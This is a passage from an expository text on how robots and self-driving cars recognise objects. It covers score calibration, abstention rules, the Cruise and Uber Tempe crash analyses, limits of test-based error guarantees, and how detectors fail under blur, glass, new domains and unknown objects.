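Developers often collect extra examples of rare objects so that the network can learn them, and a score calibrated on such a collection will be too high in use. Elkan shows how to correct it. The calculation is simplest with odds, the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is not. The corrected odds are the original odds multiplied by the base-rate odds in use and divided by the base-rate odds in the collection. A score of 0.99 means odds of 99 to 1. If half the objects in the collection were of the sought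 kind, the base-rate odds there were 1 to 1, and in use they are 1 to 999. The corrected odds are 99/999, which gives a probability of 0.09, the same 9% as in the table. The correction assumes that objects of each kind look the same as before and only their frequency has changed.

In poor conditions, a robot has to accept many more false alarms to find the same share of objects. Taylor and colleagues wanted their detector to miss no more than 20% of objects, but with a threshold chosen on clear days, it missed 28–36% at night. Lowering the threshold separately for each kind of night weather brought misses back to 20% but produced 43 to 117 false alarms per image. A car that braked for even a few of these would hardly move, though many would be off the road or too far away to matter.

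### Combining labels from several frames

A robot rarely has to rely on one picture. Its camera may take ten or more pictures a second, and the software can match the boxes that belong to the same object in successive frames, usually by predicting where each object should appear next. The software can then take a majority vote among the labels, average the scores, or update a probability with each new frame.

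The detector from the last example raises an alarm for 99% of sought objects and 1% of other objects, so each alarm multiplies the odds that the object is a sought one by 99. Those odds start at 1 to 999. The probability rises to 9% after one alarm, 91% after two, and 99.9% after three. A frame without an alarm divides the odds by 99, cancelling the effect of one alarm.

These figures assume that errors in different frames are independent, but they usually aren't. A white pill bottle that resembles a can in one frame will probably still resemble one a tenth of a second later, because the light and viewing angle are the same. If every later frame repeated the first frame's mistake, the probability would stay at 9% however many frames the robot collected. Moving the camera or adding a second type of sensor helps more than collecting more frames from the same position. Developers can also use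 recorded sequences to measure how often errors persist, and give repeated labels less weight accordingly.

Collecting more frames also takes time. A kitchen robot usually has that time, but a car at 45 mph travels 20 metres every second while its software collects them.

### When holding back is safe

A robot can abstain from acting on a label and instead stop, look again or ask a person. C. K. Chow published the basic rule for abstaining in 1970, and *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) sets it out for two categories. If the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer and c for abstaining, the program should answer "yes" when the probability of "yes" is above 1 − c, answer "no" when it is below c, and abstain in between. If c is 0.2, the program abstains when the probability is between 0.2 and 0.8.

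For the pill bottle, one error is worse than the other, so the limits shift. If asking the owner has a loss of 0.5, the robot should throw the bottle away only when p, the probability that it is trash, is above about 0.995, leave it when p is below 0.5, and ask in between. When p is 0.9, the expected loss is 9.9 for throwing it away, 0.9 for leaving it and 0.5 for asking.

Chow's rule takes the probability as given, which suits an object that could belong to either of two known categories, but for an unknown object the probability itself may be meaningless. *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers* (2025) treats abstaining on unknown objects as a separate kind of abstention, which needs its own methods for detecting inputs unlike the training data. Both kinds involve the trade-off that *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021) describes between the quality of the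 answers and the number of cases left unanswered. For example, a robot that asked its owner about every cup would make few mistakes but would be too tedious to use.

The risk of abstaining also depends on what happens while the robot does nothing. An arm with an empty gripper can stop above the table for as long as necessary. A car at speed cannot stop at once, and if it postpones the decision it keeps moving towards whatever it failed to recognise. Braking hard gives it more time, but a vehicle behind may hit it. A surgical robot can usually wait before it cuts. Once the blade is in tissue, the patient's breathing may move the tissue against it even if the robot holds it still, and any vessel already cut will keep bleeding.

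Developers therefore have to choose a fallback for each situation, and the robot may need to recognise the situation correctly to pick the right one. On October 2, 2023, a driverless Cruise taxi ran over a woman in San Francisco after another car had hit her and thrown her into its path. According to Fortune (2024), the taxi stopped but classified the crash as a side impact. It then pulled over with the woman pinned underneath, dragging her 20 feet. Pulling over is reasonable after a minor side impact, but here it caused severe injuries, and staying still would have been much safer. Krisher (2023) reported that Cruise recalled all 950 of its cars to install software that keeps them stationary in similar cases.

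### The Tempe crash of 2018

On the evening of March 18, 2018, a test car running Uber's experimental driving system killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road, away from any crosswalk. In *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) used the car's data to reconstruct the last seconds before the crash. The car was travelling at about 44 mph when its radar first detected her.

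| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None, outside the car's path |
| 5.2 | Other | Standing still, outside the car's path |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still, outside the car's path |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and other, alternating | Standing still and along the left lane, alternating |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still, outside the car's path |
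| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its path |

The changes of label did so much damage because the software predicted movement from an object's earlier positions and a goal that depended on its label. For a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane, the usual goal was to continue along that lane, while an object labelled "other" had no goal and counted as stationary. Whenever the label changed, the software stopped using the earlier positions, so it kept losing the evidence that she was walking across the road. Each time a "vehicle" or "bicycle" label lasted long enough for a new history to build up, the software predicted that she would travel along the next lane, parallel to the car.

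The system never labelled the woman crossing the road as a pedestrian, and the NTSB found that its design did not allow for people crossing outside a crosswalk. The car did not need the correct label to brake, because a record of her positions, kept through every change of label, would have shown something moving steadily towards its lane.

At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer around her. By 1.2 seconds this was no longer possible, and avoiding her would have required harder braking than Uber allowed the system to use. The software then held off braking for one second, a delay Uber called action suppression, to allow time for it to check the hazard and look for another path, or for the human operator to take over. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, Uber added the delay because it was concerned that false alarms would cause extreme and unnecessary manoeuvres.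 In effect, Uber had made the car abstain at more than 40 mph, without warning the operator when the delay began.

After the delay, the system still could not avoid the collision within its braking limit. It was not designed to brake hard just to lessen an impact, so it sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. The car was travelling at 39 mph just before it hit her. If the car had braked at Uber's limit of 7 metres per second squared from the moment the system recognised the emergency, its speed at the same point would have been under 20 mph, assuming the brakes reached that limit instantly. Real brakes take a moment to build up force, and Uber also limited how quickly the system could apply them, so the car would have slowed less.

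Recognition was only part of the cause. The NTSB gave the probable cause as the operator's failure to watch the road, because her phone had distracted her throughout the trip. She looked down about six seconds before the impact and looked up again only one second before it. An attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the collision or make it less severe. The NTSB also listed as contributing factors:

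- Uber's poor assessment of safety risks, weak oversight of its operators, and lack of measures against the inattention that automation tends to produce
- the woman's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs
- Arizona's insufficient oversight of automated-vehicle testing

Uber also had Volvo's factory-fitted collision warning and automatic braking switched off whenever its own system was driving, because the two sets of radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement with the Volvo system active. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three, although the simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly.

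After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its label changes. It also removed the one-second delay, allowed hard braking to reduce the force of an unavoidable impact, and left Volvo's systems switched on. According to the NTSB, Uber said the changes had not increased false alarms, but by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph. Uber also ran the crash data through the new software, which labelled the woman correctly at 88 metres and began braking more than four seconds before the original time of impact. Uber's engineers already knew the details of this crash, so the result is weak evidence of how the software would handle other people crossing the road.

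## What a test can prove about future errors

Uber's replay of the Tempe crash showed how its new software handled one event that its engineers already knew in detail. But a robot's maker needs to know how often the robot will make errors on objects it hasn't encountered yet. Makers usually estimate this from a test score, which requires an assumption that the test cannot check.

### The argument from representativeness

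Marino and Tamburrini described this difficulty for robots that learn from labelled examples. Step by step, their argument runs as follows:

1. A maker tests the robot on examples left out of its training. If the robot does at least as well on these as on the training examples, the maker treats the result as evidence about all other examples.
2. This inference needs a further premise. *Induction, Popper, and machine learning* (2021) quotes the usual one from a textbook by Tom Mitchell: a rule that fits a large enough set of training examples will also fit examples nobody has observed.
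3. Good results do not guarantee this, because a program can overfit, meaning that it fits peculiarities of its examples that do not hold elsewhere.
4. The prediction therefore holds only if the training and test examples resemble the cases the robot will meet. This is the representativeness assumption.
5. The test cannot establish that assumption, because an unrepresentative test can produce the same score.
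6. The prediction therefore depends on a hypothesis that may be false, and justifying it seems as hard as justifying any other inference from observed cases to unobserved ones.

Suppose a test includes 100 pill bottles, all of them white cylinders, and no other white cylinders. A network that has learned to recognise pill bottles and one that has learned to recognise white cylinders will both get a perfect score, but the second would miss an amber pill bottle.

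Marino and Tamburrini support their point about overfitting with an experiment on decision trees, an older kind of learned classifier. Overfitting lowered accuracy by 10–25% on most of the five tasks. A test on separate examples usually reveals overfitting to the training examples. Overfitting to a peculiarity that the training and test examples share is harder to detect, and the two sets can easily share one when the same engineers photograph both in the same kitchen.

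The authors developed the argument with Matteo Santoro. Santoro, Marino and Tamburrini (2008), in *Learning robots interacting with humans*, identify several background hypotheses that a personal robot needs in order to learn successfully. Robots that learn by trial and reward depend on them too, because their methods work only if certain assumptions about the surroundings are correct. Since these hypotheses are conjectures, the paper concludes, people have a limited ability to predict and control what such robots do. (Both papers go on to ask who is responsible for the damage.)

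Tests are still useful despite this argument. A detector that misses half the knives in an easy test has a serious fault, no matter how unusual the test kitchen is.

### Probably approximately correct learning

The mathematical theory of learning provides guarantees about unseen examples. *An Algorithm for Learning Smaller Representations of Models With Scarce Data* (2020) describes probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, which Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984. The aim is to find a rule that is "approximately correct", meaning that its true error rate is at most a chosen number ε. The word "probably" is there because the training examples may be unrepresentative by chance, so the program has to find such a rule with a probability of at least 1 − δ.

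The simplest case shows where the guarantee comes from. A program chooses from a list of H candidate rules, one of which is perfect, and accepts a rule only if it labels all m training examples correctly. A bad rule, with an error rate above ε, gets one random example right with a probability below 1 − ε. It gets all m right with a probability below (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm). There are fewer than H bad rules, so the probability that any of them passes is below H × e^(−εm). This is no more than δ if

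m ≥ (ln H + ln(1/δ)) / ε.

With 1,000 candidate rules, an error rate of 1% and δ at 5%, about 990 examples are enough. For a network with a million weights of 16 bits each, the same formula gives 1.1 billion examples, far more than such networks need in practice. Newer PAC-Bayes bounds use a measure of how far training has moved the network from a starting point chosen in advance, instead of counting every possible network.

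The guarantee applies to examples drawn at random from one fixed distribution, and the error rate is measured on that same distribution, so the theory assumes that the examples are representative. Marino and Tamburrini add that other conditions may be impossible to verify. The candidate rules must include a close approximation to the right one, but nobody can write down the right rule for recognising a tiger. The basic model also requires every training label to be correct.

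They also cite a proof that some simple logical rules are not PAC-learnable, but this is weaker support than they suggest. The proof only covers programs that must state their answer in the same logical form as the rule, and programs allowed to use another form can learn these rules. The proof also relies on a widely believed but unproven conjecture about computation.

Their most important objection for robotics is that PAC learning limits how often errors occur but not how disastrous they are. Suppose two robots each make one error per 1,000 objects. One mistakes a cup for a bowl, with a loss of 1, and the other throws away a full pill bottle, with the loss of 99 used earlier. Both meet the same PAC guarantee, although the second does 99 times as much harm. Engineers can bound the average loss instead, but they then need an agreed maximum loss, and the higher it is, the more examples they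 need. Even a bound on average loss does not show which objects the robot will get wrong.

Recent guarantees also depend on future inputs coming from the same distribution as the test data. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) certifies programs that grade the output of language models. If the mix of prompts changes, the certificate has to be recalculated from a labelled sample of the new mix. *Perceive With Confidence* (2024) bounds how often a navigating robot misses obstacles in new environments, provided those environments come from the same distribution as the ones used for calibration. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026), which proposes statistical certificates for regulators, relies on a separate detector to identify inputs outside the certified domain while the system is running.

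### Whether all science has the same problem

An obvious objection is that the argument would also count against human recognition and ordinary science. David Hume pointed out in the eighteenth century that no number of observations guarantees the next one, and *Methodological Blind Spots in Machine Learning Fairness* (2019) applies his problem to machine learning. A cook who has recognised pill bottles for years relies on an unproven assumption about the next bottle, and so does a chemist who expects the next sample to behave like the last. Marino and Tamburrini make this comparison themselves.

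The reply rebuts the claim that a robot is less trustworthy than a person simply because it learns from examples, but it gives no reason to believe that a particular set of test pictures resembles a particular kitchen.

Some inductions have much better support than others. Norton (2024) argues in *The Rise and Fall of Karl Popper's Anti-inductivism* that science cannot do without induction, and defends a "material" theory in which facts about the subject matter justify each inference. A chemist can measure the melting point of one pure sample of an element and generalise, because samples of the same element are alike in this respect. No comparable fact justifies generalising from a robot's errors in one family's kitchen to its errors in another's.

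*The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (2022) reaches a similar position from mathematics. Roughly, the theorems show that no learning algorithm does better than any other when averaged over all possible situations. The paper replies that many algorithms take a set of assumptions, called a model, as well as data, and can be justified relative to that model. An engineer can then ask whether the assumptions suit kitchens, which is a much more manageable question than Hume's. Miller, who follows Karl Popper, holds in *Machine Guessing I* that machine learning sheds little light on Hume's problem of induction.

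People also have a long record under real conditions. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety* (2016), note that Americans drive nearly 3 trillion miles a year, with 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. We can measure that rate without a theory of how drivers recognise pedestrians. A new robot has no such record, and a software update can make an existing robot's record out of date.

### Sampling from the place of use

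A more practical reply is to take the test examples from the place where the robot will work. According to *Explorative Experiments* (Schiaffonati, 2022), developers usually collect training data in more controlled surroundings, such as laboratories, and even they find it very hard to predict how a robot will perform in slightly different ones.

The mix of objects in a test can alone change the score considerably. Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, imagines a classifier that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. A tester with 900 cats and 100 dogs measures 94% accuracy, while one with 100 cats and 900 dogs measures 86%. Germany has about four cats for every three dogs, so the accuracy there would be 90.7%. Both testers could have reached this figure by weighting their results to match that ratio.

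Wiesbrock extends this to automatic trains by listing the tracks, signals, weather and other features a train may meet, with a probability for each combination. Testers then draw cases according to those probabilities. Ideally, they keep dividing the cases into smaller groups until the system is equally likely to fail on every case within a group. Wiesbrock admits that this is hardly possible with realistic resources, but argues that a rough statistical model is better than none.

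Testers who can draw at random from a population don't need to know its distribution, because random selection limits the likely difference between the sample and the population. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) claims that nobody can show a sample to be representative if the population's distribution is unknown, which is too strong in such cases. An opinion pollster doesn't need to know how a country will vote. In the same way, a maker could photograph a random selection of the objects on a family's table over three months without knowing in advance how many would be pill bottles.

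With random sampling, the maker no longer has to rely on the vague assumption that the pictures are typical, but must still assume that the same mix of objects will keep appearing on the table under the same conditions. This assumption is more precise and easier to believe, and the maker can partly check it by sampling again next season. But the test can't sample future objects, and the pharmacy could switch to amber bottles the day after the test ends.

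### What a test without errors shows

Even a perfectly representative test leaves room for errors. Suppose a robot labels each object wrongly with probability p, and errors on different objects are independent. The probability of n trials without an error is (1 − p)^n. To find how high p could be without making a clean test very unlikely, statisticians usually set this probability to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

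For large n, p is close to −ln(0.05)/n, or about 3/n.

| Trials without an error | Upper limit on the error rate | 3/n |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% |
| 100 | 2.95% | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.299% | 0.3% |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 0.0001% |

After 1,000 trials without an error, the error rate could still be as high as 0.3%. A single error in 1,000 trials raises that upper limit to 0.47%. Supporting a claim of one error in a million takes about three million trials without an error.

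Doctors use the same rule. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons who claimed a series of operations without deaths or complications. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* cautions that 3/n is a pessimistic limit, not a best estimate.

The 5% is how often such a test would give a misleading result. If 100 makers each tested a detector with a true error rate of 0.3% on 1,000 objects, about five of them would see no errors. A test with no errors does not establish a 95% probability that a particular detector's error rate is below 0.3%. Calculating that probability would also require a judgment about which error rates were plausible before the test.

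As failures get rarer, the amount of testing needed to measure their rate soon becomes impractical. Kalra and Paddock calculate that self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their fatality rate is no higher than that of human drivers. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Estimating the rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet.

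Aircraft software must meet an even stricter standard. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli consider a system that is allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Engineers testing a single copy would wait more than a million years on average to see the first failure.

Recognition tests can run much faster than real life. At ten images a second, a computer can process three million in about three and a half days. But someone has to find three million independent objects and label each one. At ten seconds per object, the labelling alone would take one person about four years of full-time work.

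Prior knowledge can reduce the number of trials needed. *On the Sample Complexity of End-to-end Training vs. Semantic Abstraction Training* (2016) proposes splitting a driving system into parts and using prior knowledge about each, which can give a limit far below 1/n. The calculation also includes the probability that the whole system fails although every part worked, which the paper assumes is close to zero. That assumption can be badly wrong. In Tempe, the prediction software was working as its designers had specified when it discarded the woman's earlier positions each time her label changed.

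In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a contributor to a system-safety mailing list also thinks it more realistic to ask how much test driving adds to the evidence a maker already has. He still finds the simple calculation useful because it shows what the maker could claim if nothing ever changed, and some published claims exceed even that.

### From one object to a thousand

A low error rate per object can still make an error likely over a week or two. If a robot misidentifies 0.1% of objects, and its errors are independent, the probability that it gets all 1,000 of 1,000 objects right is 0.999^1,000, or about 37%, so it has a 63% chance of making at least one error. A household robot that handles 100 objects a day handles 1,000 in ten days.

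For the chance of any error in 1,000 objects to be 1%, the error rate has to be about one in 100,000. Showing this would take roughly 300,000 trials without an error.

In the pessimistic case, where the true error rate equals the upper zero-failure limit from an error-free test of 1,000 objects, the chance of at least one error in the next 1,000 is 95%. A Bayesian calculation gives a single probability instead of a worst case, but it requires a prior, which assigns probabilities to the possible error rates before the test. If the prior treats every rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely, the chance of at least one error in the next 1,000 objects is 50%. Another standard prior, also meant to be neutral, gives 29%. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, warn that supposedly neutral priors can conflict in this way and recommend using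 whatever real information is available.

### Correlated errors, reused tests and unequal categories

All these figures depend on the objects being independent trials. If 1,000 test images show only 50 different pill bottles, with 20 images of each, they provide less evidence than 1,000 independent trials. In the worst case, the network gets either all the images of a bottle right or all of them wrong, so the test amounts to 50 trials. The upper limit on the error rate after a test with no errors is then 5.8% instead of 0.3%. If the correlation between images of the same bottle is 0.5, a common approximation gives about 95 independent trials and a limit of 3.1%. According to *SafeRestore* (2026), a paper on certifying software that restores industrial inspection images, clustered images need either sampling by cluster or an analysis that accounts for the dependence.

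Assuming that errors are independent can also make a weak detector appear to meet a safety target. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) derives requirements for software that recognises an airport sign while an aircraft is taxiing. The software may fail to confirm the sign in at most 2 of 10,000 taxi operations, and the paper treats successive images as independent trials. Under that assumption, if one detection in five images were enough, a detector that missed 18% of images would meet the target, because 0.18^5 is about 0.00019. But if every miss were caused by rain on the lens that spoiled all five images, the software would miss the sign in 18% of operations.

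If the robot's errors are correlated and come in clusters, the chance of at least one error in 1,000 objects falls below 63%, but when errors do occur, they affect more objects. In the extreme case, the robot has a 0.1% chance of getting all 1,000 wrong. If a maker's robots all run the same network, a change in pill packaging could cause the same error in every home on the same day.

Reusing a test also weakens its result. Suppose a maker tests 20 versions of a detector, each with a true error rate of 0.3%, and the versions fail on unrelated objects. The chance that at least one gets through 1,000 trials without an error is 64%, and the maker may then release that version with an unjustified claim about its error rate. Allowing for 20 attempts doubles the upper limit on the error rate from 0.3% to 0.6%. Even this correction fails if engineers use each result to improve the next version, because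 later versions are then partly fitted to the test.

Choosing a threshold after seeing the results causes the same bias. In *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers*, Ivrissimtzis, Concannon and colleagues (2024) propose testing shops' age-checking software by setting the threshold just high enough to catch every under-age person in the test. They acknowledge that this can make the software look more reliable than it would with a threshold fixed beforehand. The method can also lead to many unnecessary checks. In a simulation with 600 under-age customers, one badly misjudged case pushed the threshold to an estimated age of 26.9, at which the software would have sent 29% of adults for a manual check.

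The upper limit on the error rate can be much higher for one category than for all objects together. If 10 of the 1,000 objects in an error-free test are pill bottles, the limit is 0.3% overall but 26% for pill bottles. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes how drug-safety specialists apply the 3/n rule separately to age and sex groups for this reason. A robot with 50 categories would need about 50,000 error-free trials, 1,000 per category, to reach a limit of 0.3% in each.

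### Safe on average and safe in this case

An error rate describes a group of objects, but the robot acts on one object at a time. Suppose a maker tests a detector on 100,000 objects and finds 100 errors, 50 of them among the 1,000 pill bottles. Forty of the 1,000 bottles were photographed in evening light, and the detector got 20 of those wrong. For a pill bottle on the table this evening, the maker could correctly quote an error rate of 0.1% for all objects, 5% for pill bottles, or 50% for pill bottles in evening light.

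The narrowest group is the most relevant to the decision, but it has the fewest examples. With 20 errors in 40 trials, the true rate could be from about 34% to 66%. If the maker narrows the group further, to this brand of bottle at this angle beside this lamp, there may be no examples left. A typical detector gives the same output whenever it receives the same image, so it is either right or wrong about this exact image. Any probability between 0 and 1 reflects what the engineers don't know about the case.

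*SafeRestore* states that its certificate describes what would happen over repeated samples and does not give the probability that an individual image is safe. Conformal prediction, which returns a set of labels that contains the true label at a chosen rate, also gives a guarantee over many cases.

A maker with a thousand robots can plan around an average. If each robot handles 100 objects a day with an error rate of 0.1%, the maker should expect about 100 errors a day and can budget for replacing what the robots throw away. But the owner of a heart medicine may have only one bottle, and the robot can't use an average to find out whether that bottle is empty. It would need information about the bottle itself, such as its weight.

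## How recognition fails in unstructured environments

An error rate applies only to the conditions under which engineers measured it, and kitchens, streets and fields are not controlled to match those conditions. Distribution shift is a difference between the data used to train and test a system and the data it receives in use. A dirty lens, a glass jug, a new camera or an object absent from the training pictures can cause it. These changes impair recognition in different ways, so a robot that handles one well may still fail badly on another.

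### Blur, noise and poor exposure

Blur mixes the colours of neighbouring pixels, so the sharp outline of a knife spreads into a soft band. Noise adds random variation to each pixel and can hide fine texture. Both alter the edges and textures that a network's first layers detect, and every later layer depends on those features.

Wu (2025), in *Evaluating the Performance of Open-Vocabulary Object Detection in Low-quality Image*, measured how low image quality affects six open-vocabulary detectors. Wu made 20 altered copies of each of the 5,000 COCO validation images, one for each of five strengths of noise, blur, brightness change and file compression. The strongest noise typically shifted each colour value by about 50 on a scale of 0 to 255. The strongest blur replaced each pixel with the average of a square 12 pixels wide. Every detector searched every image for all 80 COCO categories. The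 table gives average precision (AP) for four of the six detectors.

| Detector | Original images | Strongest noise | Strongest blur | Strongest darkening | Strongest compression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OWLv2 (large) | 34.3 | 28.2 | 26.0 | 33.8 | 8.6 |
| Grounding DINO | 31.3 | 18.1 | 15.1 | 28.5 | 1.6 |
| OWL-ViT (B/16) | 24.9 | 9.0 | 9.4 | 18.6 | 0.6 |
| Detic | 22.8 | 8.5 | 8.7 | 20.4 | 0.2 |

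Under the strongest noise, the large OWLv2 lost 18% of its score and Detic lost 63%, so the choice of detector matters a great deal. Even the weakest blur cut OWL-ViT's score from 24.9 to 19.0, so Wu's conclusion that mild degradation causes no significant drop doesn't hold for all six detectors.

The smaller OWLv2 strangely scored higher on copies that software had brightened slightly (36.9) than on the original images (31.2). Brightening adds no information, and Wu doesn't explain the gain, so the scores for the originals may not be fully comparable with the rest. Comparing altered copies with each other is safer. The same detector's score fell from 35.3 with the weakest noise to 19.9 with the strongest.

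The darkening test is also easier than recognizing objects in a dim kitchen. Wu's strongest setting darkens a mid-grey pixel from 128 to about 46, but the original photograph was taken in good light. A camera in a dark room collects less light, which makes the picture noisier. It may also keep its shutter open longer, which adds motion blur. Real darkness therefore combines several effects that the table lists in separate columns.

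In *Robust Onion*, Pathak, Karuppasamy and colleagues (2026) studied where image degradation harms detectors by comparing the internal features that a network computed from clean images with those from pixelated copies. The two sets of features formed separate clusters in the early layers and overlapped more in deeper layers. Degradation therefore does most of its harm in the early layers, and the later layers only partly make up for it. The text prompt hardly helped once the visual features had deteriorated.

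To compare detectors, Pathak and colleagues divided each one's score on degraded images by its score on clean ones. On pixelated COCO images, the largest versions of a detector called GLEE kept 84–88% of their score, and the versions of YOLO-World, a much faster design, kept 14–27%. Detectors with similar image-processing networks kept similar shares, even when they differed in training data and in most other parts. A maker who installs two detectors as a check on each other may therefore gain less than expected if both use the same kind of image network. (Similar average losses don't prove that the two fail on the same pictures, though.)

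Detectors lost more accuracy on small objects than on large ones, and much less on images with fewer than three objects than on crowded ones. These differences can make a test misleading. On ODinW-13, a group of 13 image collections in which only about 10% of objects are very small, detectors kept around 60% of their score. That is nearly twice the share they kept on COCO, where about 42% of objects are very small. A maker who tests a robot only on photographs of single cups in the middle of the frame would learn little about how well it recognizes objects on a laid table at dusk.

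Both studies degraded their images artificially because matching clean and degraded photographs of the same real scene are rare. Pathak and colleagues checked their method against real driving images. Rain and snow produced little separation, but cloudy and overcast scenes produced separate clusters of features, much like some of the artificial distortions. This resemblance supports the method, but similar patterns inside a network do not guarantee similar losses of accuracy on the road.

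### Glass, mirrors and partly hidden objects

Many vision and depth-sensing methods assume that surfaces are matt, scattering light evenly in all directions. Ameen and Baskaran's *Beyond RGB-D* surveys what happens when this assumption fails. A drinking glass shows the colours and textures of whatever is behind it, so its outline is faint and its appearance changes as the camera moves. A depth camera aimed at the glass may return no distance, a distorted one, or the distance to the table behind it. A robot that fits stored models to measured points, like Jeon and colleagues' dish handler, would then have few useful points.

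Mirrors and clear glass cause opposite errors in laser scanning. A laser scanner measures how long a pulse of light takes to return, and its software calculates distance as if the pulse had travelled in a straight line. If a mirror 2 metres in front of a robot reflects a chair 1.5 metres from the mirror, the pulse travels 3.5 metres before it hits the chair, so the software places the chair 1.5 metres behind the mirror. If most of the light passes through a glass door and returns from a wall 5 metres beyond it, the software misses the door and records free space all the way to the wall.

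These errors remain in the robot's map. Ameen and Baskaran describe mapping software that treats reflections as real objects, which duplicates parts of a room and can cause errors in the robot's estimate of its own position. Networks that estimate depth from a single photograph can also produce depth maps that look plausible but are wrong near glass. Sometimes a pixel has two correct distances, one to the glass and one to the object behind it. A robot needs the nearer distance when driving, but it needs both to pick up a cup inside a glass cabinet.

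Networks can struggle to recognise objects that are partly hidden or in an unusual position. If a napkin covers the handle of a cup, or the cup stands upside down, some of the features the network relies on are missing or look different. In *Identifying the Unknown*, Allgeuer, Habekost and Wermter (2026) built a demanding test of this on a humanoid robot's table. They arranged random selections from 28 objects in 117 scenes and photographed each scene from five head positions. The pictures include reflections, shadows, overlapping objects, upside-down objects and fisheye lens distortion. Some of the objects are also unusual, such as tins without lids and vegetables made of felt.

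The system first finds anything added to the table, using a network that learned what the empty workspace looks like. Another network then names each object without a list of candidates. The system scored 47.1 AP, or 59.0 with a list of possible names, and did better than the open-vocabulary detectors it was compared with. The test combines all its difficulties, so the results don't separate errors caused by reflections from those caused by unusual positions. The objects' small size was another difficulty. The median object measured 99 pixels across in the original image, but only about 14 at the resolution the object-finding network used.

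Pathak and colleagues report that the amount of overlap between objects made almost no difference to how robust detectors were. But their measure only shows whether overlap makes the effect of pixelation worse. For example, if unobstructed cups scored 60 on clean images and 30 on pixelated ones, and half-hidden cups scored 40 and 20, both groups would have kept 50% of their clean-image score, even though the half-hidden cups were harder to recognise in both kinds of image.

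### New rooms, streets and cameras

A network learns whichever features separated the categories in its training pictures, and some of those features may not work elsewhere. For example, the mugs in one household may all be white, while those in the next are all patterned. To measure the effect, Gladkova and colleagues trained copies of one detector on different image collections and tested each copy on its own collection and on others. For indoor scenes, they used SUN RGB-D and ARKitScenes. The table gives the share of objects located, where any box that overlaps an object by at least 0.15 counts whatever its label, and AP, which also requires the right label.

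| Tested on | Trained on | Objects located | AP |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARKitScenes | ARKitScenes | 29.8% | 16.6 |
| ARKitScenes | SUN RGB-D | 27.3% | 3.0 |
| SUN RGB-D | SUN RGB-D | 58.3% | 5.2 |
| SUN RGB-D | ARKitScenes | 45.0% | 4.6 |

On ARKitScenes, the copy trained elsewhere located nearly as many objects as the copy trained there, but its AP was less than a fifth as high. Gladkova and colleagues conclude that locating objects carries over to new places but recognising them does not. They attribute the loss mainly to false positives, including labels for things that were not there. The results on SUN RGB-D do not fit this conclusion, because the copy trained elsewhere located 23% fewer objects while its AP was only 12% lower. The two collections also use different lists of categories, 15 in one and 83 in the other, so the comparison changes the categories as well as the rooms.

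The outdoor results depended heavily on the training collection. A copy of the detector trained on KITTI's driving scenes scored 12.9 on KITTI, 2.8 on the nuScenes driving collection and 1.4 on Argoverse 2. A copy trained on nuScenes scored higher on the two unfamiliar collections (9.7 on KITTI and 15.0 on Argoverse 2) than on nuScenes itself (8.0). Gladkova and colleagues suggest that a few very hard categories pull down the nuScenes average. A buyer comparing a robot's scores in two cities therefore needs to know how hard each test was to judge how well the robot has adapted.

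A change of camera can cause errors even in a familiar room. An object's width in pixels equals the lens's focal length in pixels times the object's real width, divided by its distance. Suppose a robot's software assumes a focal length of 600 pixels, but the maker has fitted a lens with a focal length of 900. A cup 8 centimetres wide and 80 centimetres away covers 900 × 8 / 80, or 90 pixels. The software calculates its distance as 600 × 8 / 90, or about 53 centimetres, so the gripper closes about 27 centimetres in front of the cup. Gladkova and colleagues gave this detector the correct lens measurements for every image, so their figures exclude such errors.

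### Familiar labels for unknown objects

A detector may find an unknown object and give it a known label with a high confidence score. Softmax makes this possible, and large feature values can make it worse. In the earlier example, scores of 4 for cup, 2 for bowl and 1 for can gave "cup" a share of 0.84. In a simple last layer, each score is a weighted sum of the features. If an unusual object doubles every feature, the scores become 8, 4 and 2, and the share for "cup" rises to 0.98, even though the object is further from anything in the training pictures.

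*OOVDet* (Su, Huang and Chen, 2026) tested 13 methods for rejecting such objects. In the smaller of two tests, the detectors trained on ten categories, received the names of five more, and had to treat objects from another five as unknown. The larger test used 20 trained, 20 named and 40 unknown categories.

| | Smaller test | Larger test |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown objects given a familiar label, best method | 2,142 | 4,222 |
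| Unknown objects given a familiar label, worst method | 2,753 | 8,252 |
| Share of unknown objects reported as unknown, best method | 56.4% | 27.6% |

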